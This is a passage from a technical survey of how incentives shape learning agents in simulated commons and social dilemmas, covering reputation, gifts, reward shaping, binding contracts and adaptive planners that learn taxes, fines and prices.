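Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, take this furthest. They placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent's reputation rose when it cooperated and fell when it defected, but no agent saw any reputations. The average reputation of an agent's neighbours, from 0 to 1, set the weight of their payoffs in its learning. At 0, the agent learned only from its own payoff, and at 1, only from theirs.

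Zhao and colleagues describe reputation in this model as information that shapes learning, and stress that the game's payoffs don't change. But the quantity that each agent learns to increase does change. If $d$ is what an agent gains by defecting and $w$ is its neighbours' average reputation, cooperating immediately pays in this model when

$$w \cdot \frac{1 + d}{4} > (1 - w)\, d.$$

With $d = 0.4$, that requires an average reputation above about 0.53. Cooperation raises reputations, which makes further cooperation more rewarding, and defection has the opposite effect. This feedback helps explain why the population tipped from one extreme to the other. It reached full cooperation when $d$ was 0.42 or less, fell into full defection when $d$ was much higher, and could end in either state at values in between, such as 0.47.

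One way to tell these designs apart is to ask what an agent would lose by behaving badly if nobody ever acted on its reputation:

| Design | What a badly behaved agent would lose |
|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, without the self-play bonus | Nothing |
| Lin and colleagues | Nothing |
| McKee and colleagues | Up to several apples' worth of reward per step |
| Wu and Silva | Up to 2 per step, compared with an agent in perfect standing |
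| Zhao and colleagues | Whatever its neighbours lose, in proportion to their reputation |

In the last three, an agent's reputation directly changes its reward, so the designers have mostly replaced an information mechanism with a reward mechanism. Lin and colleagues make a similar objection to LR2, an earlier method that adds an agent's reputation to its reward. They argue that LR2 builds in the conclusion its developers wanted to demonstrate, that a good reputation is worth having.

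The replacement is still useful. A tax needs someone to measure conduct, and Wu and Silva's agents did this collectively, using what each happened to see. A built-in concern for reputation is also quite plausible as a model of people, and McKee and colleagues' human players behaved much as their agents did. But the replacement doesn't help a designer who controls the scores and not the agents' rewards, as when the agents belong to different owners. That designer has to make sure that enough agents act on the scores from the beginning. In a game where punishing a cheat didn't reduce the punisher's reward, it was enough for about one agent in five to be a fixed reciprocator. In a commons where enforcement takes time away from harvesting, the designer would also have to find a way to compensate the enforcers.

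## Which incentives change what a selfish agent should do?

An incentive changes what a selfish agent should do only if it changes which policy earns the agent the most. An agent can learn the exact size of a penalty or bonus and still have the same best response. This happens with penalties that are too small, with voluntary gifts in simple games, and with a kind of bonus that researchers use because it doesn't change best responses. Binding contracts can make restraint the best response, but agents may need special training to use them.

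### A penalty smaller than the gain

Catching an eleventh fish in the lake earns an agent a net 0.6, so under a charge of 0.5 it still earns 0.1. An agent that learns this correctly will keep overfishing, and the charge will reduce its reward without saving any fish. A fine of 1.5 that applies to only one offence in three does no better, because it also averages 0.5 per offence.

The best response also changes abruptly. It is to overfish under charges of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but it reverses at 0.7. A designer who tests only the first three will see overfishing each time and may conclude that the agents don't respond to charges. In practice, learning agents change their behaviour less abruptly, because an agent can easily miss a difference of 0.1 per round while four others are changing their behaviour too.

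### Gifts that a selfish agent should not give

Agents could also reward one another for restraint. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) adds an action that lets agents give some of their own reward to others. An agent might use it to reward a neighbour for leaving the last apple in a patch.

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved that in a one-shot game, where each agent acts only once, this option leaves the equilibria as they were. If agent $i$ gives away $g_i$, and the others share each gift equally, gifts change its reward by

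$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j.$$

The agent controls only the first term. It earns $g_i$ more by keeping its gift, whatever the others do, so nobody gives anything in equilibrium. The equilibria are therefore the same as in the original game without gifts.

The proposition covers only equilibria in which agents don't randomise, but the same reasoning rules out gifts in equilibria where they do. The more important condition is that agents choose their gifts and actions simultaneously, so a gift can't depend on what its recipient does. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated games are different. In a repeated game, an agent could choose to hold back only after rounds in which it received a gift, so giving might benefit the giver.

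Even in a repeated game, gifts might be too small to make restraint worthwhile. An agent in the lake needs at least 0.6 in gifts to give up the eleventh fish. Its restraint saves each of the other four agents only 0.4, so at least two of them would have to contribute, and each would prefer that the others do so.

Lupu and Precup tested gifts in Harvest with ten deep Q-learners, which could also tag each other. The agents gave less and less during training, until they almost stopped. Even so, groups whose gifts came out of the giver's own reward largely avoided the collapse in harvest that groups without gifts suffered between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The groups without gifts then recovered by tagging one another, as in the 2017 experiment.

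Lupu and Precup attribute this mainly to a side effect of training. Agents act at random early on, so they sometimes gave gifts, and each gift reduced their reward by 1 if anyone was in range. They could avoid the loss by tagging whoever stood in front of them. They therefore learned to aim the tagging beam before apples became scarce, and could use it as soon as they needed to. Groups that gave from a separate budget, without reducing their own reward, collapsed just like groups without gifts.

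Lupu and Precup switched off both beams in the trained agents and found that every group had become greedy by the end of training. The agents that lost reward when they gave gifts had become greedy more slowly, so the gifts may have encouraged some restraint for a while.

Gifts can make a lasting difference if a game already has a good equilibrium that agents have trouble finding. Wang and colleagues showed this in a stag hunt. Two agents that hunted together earned 2 each, and an agent that foraged earned 1 whatever its partner did. When a lone hunter lost 6, the agents learned to hunt together in 8.6% of 1,024 runs without gifts and 21.4% with them. When a lone hunter lost only 2, gifts slightly lowered the share of runs in which agents learned to hunt together, from 25.4% to 22.0%. Wang and colleagues think early gifts make hunting less risky. That can't be the whole explanation, because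 in a one-shot game the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages.

Sharing changes the best response when agents can't back out of it. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes agents that give others a share of all their rewards. The shares are based on an estimate of each agent's relationship with the others, so an agent does not choose them to maximise its own reward. If all five agents in the lake had to share everything equally, catching the eleventh fish would lower each agent's reward by 0.2, including the catcher's, because the group loses 1 in total. A selfish agent would leave this arrangement before overfishing if it could.

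### Bonuses that add up to a constant

Another approach is to reward agents when the stock rises and penalise them when it falls. Depending on the formula, this may leave their best responses unchanged.

Researchers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which they call reward shaping. Careless shaping can teach the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for reaching a useful place may keep leaving and returning to collect it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this for a single learner. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures how promising each state is. When the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

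$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this never changes which policy is best.

In the lake, let the potential be the number of fish, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the stock stays at 100, each agent receives $0.9 \times 100 - 100 = -10$ per round. The reward is negative because next round's fish count for less than this round's. Three possible histories give the following totals:

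| What happens to the stock | Shaping reward in each round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 100 | −10 every round | −100 |
| It drops to 98, then returns to 100 | −11.8, then −8, then −10 every round | −100 |
| It drops to 0 in the first round | −100, then 0 every round | −100 |

For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the single large penalty for helping to empty the lake equals the discounted sum of the endless series of small penalties for preserving it.

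Catching the eleventh fish lowers the next stock by 2, so the agent immediately loses $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, more than the 0.7 needed to deter it. But in the next round the formula subtracts 98 instead of 100, so the agent gets 2 back, which is worth 1.8 after discounting and cancels the whole penalty. An agent that cared only about the current round would therefore leave the fish alone, while one that looks ahead would still take it.

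The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states. Every potential except the first and last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the game never ends and the potential has an upper limit, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the game started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

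Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to groups. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, potential-based shaping does not change an agent's best response. The equilibria therefore stay the same no matter how many agents receive the extra reward, and if selfish agents had reason to deplete the commons before shaping, they still do afterward.

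Shaping can still affect what agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping affects a Q-learner's behavior in exactly the same way as adding the potential to its initial reward estimates. Different initial estimates lead agents to explore differently, so they may reach a different equilibrium. Shaping could therefore help agents find restraint in a lake where it is already an equilibrium.

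### The condition on the final state

Most simulations end, which leaves the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$. The agents' choices affect the final state, so this term can change their best responses. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when it ends after a fixed number of steps, as in Harvest.

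Suppose 100 fish are left in the last round of the lake game. If the final potential is zero, the shaping reward is −100 whatever the agents do, and each of them should catch as many fish as it can. Fish left in the water double in number, up to the limit of 100. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, each fish left therefore adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to every agent's reward below that limit, while catching a fish earns an agent only 1. It is then an equilibrium for the agents to take ten fish each and leave 50.

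Other mistakes can lead agents to worse outcomes. In an example from Grześ, two agents can reach final states worth 10, 9 or −10. Neither would normally settle for −10, but a large enough potential on that state creates an equilibrium in which both go there.

A designer who wants to change behaviour needs a different kind of reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that any shaping reward without this form can change the equilibria of some game. In the lake, it's enough to stop subtracting the old stock. If each agent receives a bonus for every fish in the lake after each round, taking an eleventh fish loses it the bonus on two fish. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking that fish would gain the agent 0.64 without the bonus, so a bonus above 0.32 per fish makes it better off leaving the fish. With 100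 fish in the lake, each agent would then receive a total bonus of more than 32 per round, over three times the value of its catch.

Researchers still use potential-based shaping for tasks where the original goal is sound and agents only need help reaching it. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses it to reward agents for their contributions to a shared task, partly because it leaves the equilibria unchanged. In a commons, however, the agents' original goals lead them to overuse the resource.

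### A contract for two prisoners

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested binding contracts between learning agents. One agent proposes who will pay whom, and under what conditions. If all the others accept, the simulation makes the payments automatically for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game. Agents can still take any action under a contract, but they cannot avoid the payments.

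Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector must pay 1.5 to a cooperator:

| What the two agents do | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

The contract makes cooperation the best response to anything the other agent does, because cooperating then earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whereas defecting always earns 1 more without the contract. Both agents should also want to sign, because they can expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it. Once they have signed, both cooperate and neither pays.

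The transfer changes the best response only if it is above 1. With a transfer of 0.8, a lone defector would get −0.8, which is better than the −1 it would get by cooperating.

A gift and a contract can transfer the same amount of reward, but an agent decides whether to give a gift when it would be better off keeping the reward. It signs a contract earlier, when its promise can still influence the other agent.

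### Why contracts work in theory, and who gains

Christoffersen and colleagues proved the much more general result that, with a suitable set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes the group's total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's policy is a best response from every state, including states the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat never to do a job, even under a contract that makes it profitable.

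The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Agents see the complete state of the game.
- Contracts can attach a transfer to any combination of state and actions, as well as to signing. The transfers can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one step. This is the most an agent could earn in the whole game.
- Only one agent makes proposals.

The proof starts with what the other agents will accept. None of them will sign a contract that leaves it worse off than playing without one. Let $W^*$ be the highest total reward the group can reach, and $V_j$ what agent $j$ would earn without a contract. The proposer, agent $i$, can then earn at most

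$$W^* - \sum_{j \neq i} V_j.$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that has two parts. The first is a fine for departing from the best plan for the group, large enough that no agent departs from it. The second is a signing fee for each agent, equal to everything that agent gains from the contract. Because the proposer keeps whatever is left of the total, it earns the most by choosing the plan with the highest total.

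The signing fee leaves the other agents indifferent between accepting and refusing, so they might refuse. If they did, the proposer could get them to accept by offering each a tiny gain, but it could always do better by making that gain a little smaller, so it would have no best offer. Refusal therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

The proposer therefore takes all the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could charge a signing fee of 1. The other agent would end up with −2, the same as without a contract, while the proposer would get 0. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair and suggest limiting the transfers, though this might reduce the total payoff.

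The theorem fails if agents take turns to propose, though this might seem fairer. An agent that expects a later offer from another agent has a reason to steer the game towards a situation where it can refuse and still do well. It may do this even if it leaves the group worse off.

### Contracts in Harvest

In Harvest, Christoffersen and colleagues offered the agents a much simpler set of contracts, each defined by a single number from 0 to 10. Whenever an agent took an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of five, it had to transfer that amount to the other agents, split equally among them. There was no tagging beam, so time-outs can't explain any improvement.

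A contract of this kind works like a tax that the agents choose for themselves. With a transfer of 2, an agent that eats an isolated apple gains 1 and gives up 2, so it should leave the apple even if a rival is nearby. The rival has the same reason to leave it.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents with PPO, five times each. They compared contracts against selfish play, gift-giving, and a single controller trained to maximise the group's total reward. With four and eight agents, contracts led to larger harvests than selfish play or gift-giving, and did at least as well as the single controller. But contracts needed a special training method to achieve this.

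Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues as showing that gifts cannot change a game's equilibria, and the failure of gifts fits that proof. But the proof covers only one-shot games. An episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, so agents could in principle have learned to make their restraint depend on earlier gifts. The experiment is evidence that PPO agents don't easily learn this.

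The theorem doesn't cover the experiment either. The contracts varied only by a single number, which is far from a full set of contracts, and the agents saw only selected facts, such as the nearest apple and how many apples each agent had just eaten. Christoffersen and colleagues also decided in advance that agents should lose reward for taking isolated apples, so the agents had to find a suitable penalty but not discover which behaviour was harmful.

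### Learning to play before learning to sign

When Christoffersen and colleagues added contracts to the games and trained the agents as usual, the results were good in the prisoner's dilemma but poor in Harvest and in the river-cleaning game Cleanup with larger groups. The agents had to learn at the same time which contract to propose, whether to accept it and how to play under it.

Suppose an agent proposes a transfer of 2 early in training, before anyone has learned to leave isolated apples alone. The agents keep eating these apples, the patches still die, and the contract appears to bring no benefit, so the proposer tries something else. The agents then rarely play under a transfer of 2, so they don't learn how to respond to it, and the proposer never finds out how well it could have worked. Christoffersen and colleagues similarly suggest that early estimates of a contract's value are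 unreliable when responding to contracts is hard to learn, and that the proposer then explores too few contracts.

The solution, called MOCA, separates the two kinds of learning. In the first phase, which takes up about nine-tenths of training, the program imposes randomly drawn contracts on the agents. The agents learn how to play under each contract and how much they can expect to earn. In the second phase, the program freezes their play and trains them only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

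The second phase also makes acceptance easier. If seven agents each accept with probability one half, all seven accept less than 1% of the time, so the proposer rarely observes a contract taking effect. MOCA therefore bases acceptance on two randomly chosen agents during training, which raises the chance of acceptance to 25%.

With MOCA, contracts worked in the games where ordinary training had failed. This suggests that the incentive was adequate but the agents had not learned the response that would have benefited them. In a simple investment game, however, ordinary training on contracts did better than MOCA, perhaps because early experience was already a good guide to which contracts were worth proposing.

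The exception to the good results was two-agent Harvest, where selfish agents without contracts had the largest harvest, ahead of both MOCA and the single controller. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that the map was large enough for two agents to keep out of each other's way, so there was little conflict to resolve. The contracts can't have forced a smaller harvest, because the agents could have chosen a transfer of 0, which is the same as no contract, so the shortfall must have come from learning. Someone who tested contracts only on pairs of agents would have concluded that they were useless or even harmful.

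### Later work on contracts

In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024) study contracts that an outside party, the principal, offers to a group of learning agents. The principal can also recruit more agents. In the basic model, agent $i$ receives a share $\alpha_i$ of the principal's result $G$ and bears the cost $c_i$ of its own effort. If an agent's effort costs 2 and raises the result by 10, the agent gains from it only if its share exceeds 0.2.

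The search must find a contract under which each agent plays a best response and each existing agent expects to earn at least as much as it did before the contract. Molina Concha and colleagues check the second condition explicitly but assume that their learning method satisfies the first. That assumption may be wrong, since PPO agents in Harvest failed to learn good responses until Christoffersen and colleagues changed the training.

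Larger groups also remain a challenge. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves tests with more agents to future work.

### Fines that agents keep

Agents can also penalise one another without prior agreement, but punishing usually reduces the punisher's own reward. In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien let the punisher keep the fine, so punishing increased its reward instead.

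In each round of the games, an agent chose its own action and named an action it wanted to penalise. If its partner had chosen the named action, the partner paid the agent a fine. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gained an agent 0.5, a fine of 2 led ordinary Q-learners to full cooperation after about 500 rounds. Without fines, some runs ended in mutual defection.

Agents could fine any act, including cooperation, so this is not simply a case of a penalty larger than the gain. If everybody cooperates, an agent that fines cooperation collects 2 every round, while one that fines defection collects nothing. Once enough agents fine cooperation, agents do better by defecting, which makes fining defection profitable again. Schmid and colleagues analysed the game and found such cycles, but no stable equilibrium of full cooperation. With their payoffs, the only equilibrium of a single round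 has both agents cooperating half the time.

The learners did much better than that. Schmid and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents explored less as training went on. They may have settled into cooperation and stopped exploring before they discovered that they could profit by fining cooperators.

Tests with larger groups support this explanation. Schmid and colleagues had 32, 64 or 128 agents play a game in which each could contribute to a public good, and matched them in random pairs to fine each other. Cooperation rose above 90% at every group size. In the group of 64, about 50 agents learned to cooperate and fine defectors, though hardly any defectors were left. About ten others cooperated and fined other cooperators, which earned them 160 from nearly every partner. The 50 could have earned more by doing the same, so they were not playing a best response, but the group was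 better off because they fined only defectors.

Larger fines led to more cooperation, probably because a penalty deters a selfish agent only if it exceeds the gain from defecting. The settings that Schmid and colleagues list would make that gain just under 1, but the returns they plot imply that it was many times larger. On that scale, the gain would be about 30 in a group of 32, 62 in a group of 64 and 126 in a group of 128. The smallest fines they tested in these groups were 20, 50 and 60 respectively, which were below the gain, while all the larger fines were above it.

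## Can a program learn the mechanism while the agents learn to respond?

Programs have learned fines, prices and allocation rules that protect a simulated commons better than standard alternatives. The main difficulty is that an incentive takes effect only after the agents have learned from it, and by then the program may have changed it. Researchers have mostly tested these programs on the same kind of agents used in training, although one team later tested its program successfully on people.

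The right fine often depends on how much of the resource is left, what the other agents are doing and how well they have learned to harvest, so a designer may struggle to calculate it in advance. In adaptive mechanism design, a program called a planner adjusts the mechanism as it observes how the agents behave.

### A problem inside a problem

Let $\eta$ be the settings of the mechanism, such as the charge on each fish over ten, and let $\theta^i$ be the numbers that determine agent $i$'s policy. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the planner's task as one optimisation that contains another:

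$$\max_{\eta}\; J^{P}(\eta, \hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta^i = \arg\max_{\theta^i} J^i(\theta, \eta) \;\text{ for every agent } i.$$

Here $J^i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward, including any incentives, and $J^P$ is the planner's measure of the group outcome, minus any cost of the incentives. The planner searches for settings that work well once every agent has adapted to them.

Most planners change the mechanism's settings while the agents are still learning, because waiting for the agents to adapt each time would take too many episodes. A planner that waited would choose some settings, train the agents until they stopped changing, measure the result and start again. If the agents took 4,000 episodes to adapt and the planner tried 1,000 settings, this would take four million episodes.

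The simplest approach is to make the planner a reinforcement learner too. Suppose it raises the charge in the lake from 0.5 to 0.7, and the agents can't see the charge. They play the whole episode with their existing policies, so the catch stays the same and the planner gets no evidence that 0.7 is better. The agents fish less only in later episodes, after learning from the charge. If the planner has gone back to 0.5 by then, it credits the improvement to 0.5. Yang and colleagues point out that such a planner can learn only by luck, for example if it happens to repeat its earlier choice in the episode where the benefit appears.

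### One update in the lake

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, took a different approach, in which the planner calculates how the agents' next learning step depends on the incentives. The lake can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent takes the eleventh fish with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so a higher $\theta$ means more overfishing. Taking the fish gains the agent 0.6 minus the charge $u$, and loses the group 1. One update then has four steps:

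1. The agent changes $\theta$ in the direction that raises its own expected reward. With a step size of 1, the new value is $\hat\theta = \theta + q(1-q)(0.6-u)$.
2. The planner works out how a slightly higher charge would have changed that step. The answer is $-q(1-q)$ per unit of charge.
3. It works out how a change in $\hat\theta$ affects the group's total reward. If $\hat q$ is the new probability of overfishing, the answer is $-\hat q(1-\hat q)$.
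4. It multiplies the two answers. The product is positive, so it raises the charge.

If the agent overfishes half the time and there is no charge yet, its learning step raises $q$ from 0.5 to about 0.54. The agent now overfishes more often, but the product is still about 0.06, so the planner raises the charge. It can do this before the agent improves because it can calculate that $q$ would have risen more slowly under a higher charge. Repeated updates eventually take the charge past 0.6, and from then on the agent learns to overfish less.

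With many agents and settings, the same calculation becomes

$$\nabla_\eta J^P = \sum_i \left(\nabla_\eta \hat\theta^i\right)^{\mathsf T} \nabla_{\hat\theta^i} J^P,$$

where the first factor corresponds to step 2 and the second to step 3. Any direct cost of the incentives is subtracted separately.

Baumann and colleagues calculate the second factor using the agents' policies before the learning step, which is accurate enough if the step is small. Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, has the agents take the step and play another episode, then measures the second factor in that episode. The agents also use that episode for their next update to save time.

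In both methods, the planner needs the agents' policies and information about how they learn, which are easy to get in a simulation but unlikely to be available when the agents belong to different owners. It can instead estimate the policies from the agents' actions, but it still has to assume something about how they learn.

### When the planner can be switched off

Baumann and colleagues tested their planner on pairs of learners in three games, each lasting 4,000 episodes. At first, each learner cooperated a quarter of the time. The planner could add or subtract up to 3 from each learner's reward, in games where mutual cooperation earned 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The table shows how often both learners cooperated at the end of training:

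| Game | No planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the planner only had to lead the learners to it. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a learner gains by defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation broke down without the planner. (In Chicken, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating.) When overuse is the best response in a commons, users likewise gain by defecting, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a planner would have to remain in place.

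The planner might not have to intervene often, however. In the prisoner's dilemma, it started by rewarding cooperation. Once the learners usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which took less intervention because defection had become rare. The amount of reward and punishment it handed out per round fell towards zero.

These results came from games with only two agents and two actions, and relied on exact calculations of how each policy affected rewards. When the planner had to use noisy estimates from play instead, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in chicken, but stayed at 96% in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner also handed out more incentives, an average of 3.31 per round instead of 0.77.

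### Paying another agent to pull a lever

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the planner's job to the agents. Each agent, called LIO, has an ordinary policy and a separate neural network that sets how much reward to give the others. That network learns by calculating how these rewards will change the others' next policies and how those changes will affect the giver's own reward.

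Selfish agents have no reason to reward others in a one-shot game, but the rewards an LIO agent gives influence what the recipient learns, so the giver may benefit in later episodes.

In their test game, Escape Room, an agent that leaves through a door earns 10. The door opens only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The group can earn at most 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and at most 8 with three agents and two needed. LIO agents came close to both limits. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards solved the game in only some of the 20 runs.

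In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, two LIO agents also learned to divide the work. One cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. In Escape Room, LIO agents that had to estimate their partners' policies from observed behaviour still succeeded, but learned more slowly.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues used MetaGrad as a central planner in larger versions of Escape Room. The planner's score was the group's total reward minus the incentives it gave the agents. It reached the best possible score both with five agents and two needed at the lever (about 26) and with ten agents and five needed (about 40). A planner that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the tuning runs.

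Ordinary learning does badly here partly because small incentives achieve nothing. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1, so the door stays shut whether the incentive is 0.1 or 0.9. If the planner evaluates incentives only by whether the group's reward rises, it gets no signal that 0.9 is closer to working. MetaGrad does get that signal, because it calculates that 0.9 weakens the agents' tendency to avoid the lever.

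### Why the agents may not follow

Even MetaGrad's calculation works poorly if the agents have almost stopped trying the behaviour the planner is meant to encourage. In the lake example, an agent that overfished half the time gave the planner a signal of about 0.06. If the agent overfishes 99% of the time, the signal falls to about 0.0001, over 600 times smaller. Because the agent so rarely holds back, its learning step would be tiny under any moderate charge. The 2020 LIO agents avoided this by always choosing some actions at random, although the share of random actions fell during training.

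Entirely random play doesn't help the planner much either, because even a well-chosen incentive brings little benefit at first if agents can't yet clean a river or leave apples to regrow. Agents that proposed their own contracts in Harvest faced the same problem.

A cost on incentives can then push them towards zero. Suppose the planner pays an agent for holding back instead of charging it for overfishing. The payment has the same effect on the agent's learning step as a charge of the same size, but the planner also counts a fraction $\alpha$ of what it pays as a loss. The planner raises the payment only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.12 when the agent overfishes half the time, or below about 0.01 when the agent overfishes 99% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the planner would cut the payment in both cases, because it would weigh the whole payment against the benefit of one small learning step.

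Baumann and colleagues set their cost weight at only 0.0002. The cost can drive incentives to zero before their effect on learning becomes measurable. The 2020 LIO paper describes this as an unsolved problem and suggests looking for a way to prevent it.

The agents may also respond to an old version of the rule. Suppose the planner raises the charge steadily from zero, and an agent judges the eleventh fish by its average reward over all its attempts. The average charge is then half the current one, so the agent keeps overfishing until the charge reaches 1.2, twice what is needed. Agents that give more weight to recent rewards adjust sooner. If they can also observe the charge, they can respond to each new level directly once they have learned how the charge affects their reward.

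A planner can even forget what it has learned. In tests with scripted cleaners, Yang and colleagues found that LIO agents that collected apples in Cleanup had learned to give larger rewards for shots that removed waste than for shots that missed. After 40,000 training episodes, however, the agents also rewarded misses, probably because the partners they trained with no longer missed and so gave them no examples to learn from.

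### Taxes that changed during training

Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist is a well-known planner that learned to set income taxes by ordinary reinforcement learning in a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build. Agents with different skills collect resources, trade them and build houses to earn coins. Resources always grow back, so this isn't a commons that agents can destroy, but the planner faces the same difficulty of teaching agents that are still learning.

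Yang and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the system in 2022 to compare it with MetaGrad. In their version, an episode has 100 steps and ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets, and at the end the simulation shares the revenue equally among all agents. The planner tries to maximise total coins multiplied by a measure of equality. The agents' observations include figures derived from the current tax rates, so they can learn to respond as soon as the rates change.

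Zheng and colleagues found they also needed to phase in the taxes to keep training stable. They first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced the planner and gradually raised the maximum tax rate it could set.

Yang and colleagues ran the rebuilt planner with and without this phasing, four times each. Without it, the planner taxed agents of every skill level more heavily than MetaGrad did, the agents built and traded less, and social welfare was lower. With phasing, welfare was briefly high early on but ended no higher than under fixed US federal tax rates, which Zheng and colleagues' original planner had outperformed. Yang and colleagues suggest that suddenly introducing a planner may disrupt agents already adapted to an untaxed economy, and that the phasing schedule is hard to tune. They also used a smaller map than the original, so their results don't show that the original system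 fails.

Without phasing, MetaGrad produced higher welfare than both alternatives. With phasing, it again beat the rebuilt planner, but welfare suddenly dropped in one of its four runs.

In one of the runs with phasing, MetaGrad was taxing skilled agents so heavily by episode 1,300 that everyone had nearly the same income. Welfare rose sharply because equality improved at once, while the agents took time to learn that work no longer paid. Production then fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900 and recovered after the planner changed its rates. MetaGrad looks only one learning step ahead, so it can miss harm that takes thousands of episodes to develop. A planner in a commons could make a similar mistake by allowing larger catches now that reduce the future stock.

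### Prices for fish

In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) tested a planner that set prices in a fishery. They used the same model of fish stocks as the experiment in which a shared clock helped agents take turns, but with four resources, eight harvesters and a market where the harvesters sold their catch. In the comparison runs, the market set prices so that supply equalled demand.

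The planner saw the stocks, each harvester's effort and information about the buyers. Each harvester saw only the previous prices and its own last effort and reward. All of them learned at the same time with PPO, for 2,400 episodes of up to 500 steps. The planner's reward combined the harvesters' income, the buyers' satisfaction, fairness and how far the stocks had fallen below their natural level, where they settle when nobody fishes.

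Fishing cost nothing in these runs, so multiplying every price by the same factor would multiply every policy's reward by that factor and leave the best response unchanged. To protect the stocks, the planner has to vary prices over time or between resources. For instance, it could pay less when stocks are low, so that harvesters gain by waiting.

Conversely, Danassis and colleagues proved that even a sole owner, who would normally protect its stock, should fish at full effort if today's price is high enough compared with future prices. In one five-year example, a first-month price about 48 times any later price is enough.

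The planner helped most when resources were scarce. The table gives averages from the last 400 training episodes of eight runs:

| Who set the prices | Stock below its natural level | Episodes in which a resource ran out | Shortest episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market | 97.3% | 9.8% | 48 steps |
| Planner with all four goals | 82.1% | 4.6% | 180 steps |
| Planner rewarded only for stocks | 63.3% | 2.2% | 258 steps |

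This is an improvement, but even the best planner left the stocks severely depleted. When resources were more plentiful, stocks were 34% below their natural level with market prices and 28.5% below with the four-goal planner. Harvesters and buyers were each about 7% worse off with that planner. A planner rewarded only for stocks brought the shortfall down to 26%, but harvesters lost 31% of their income.

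The four-goal planner's prices were on average between 170% and 437% higher than the market's, depending on the resource. Danassis and colleagues therefore trained another version with a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the difference to between 17% and 20%. They conclude that the penalty had little effect on the original goals and that the planner could work as a small adjustment to the market. But with this version the fish stocks were 33.6% below their natural level, almost as far below as with market prices alone.

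Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in Escape Room but worked in the fishery. Harvesters earn something at almost any price, so the planner gets some feedback whatever it does. Yang and colleagues give the same explanation for why an ordinary planner did relatively well in the simulated economy. In the fishery, harvesters can also see the last prices and respond within the same episode.

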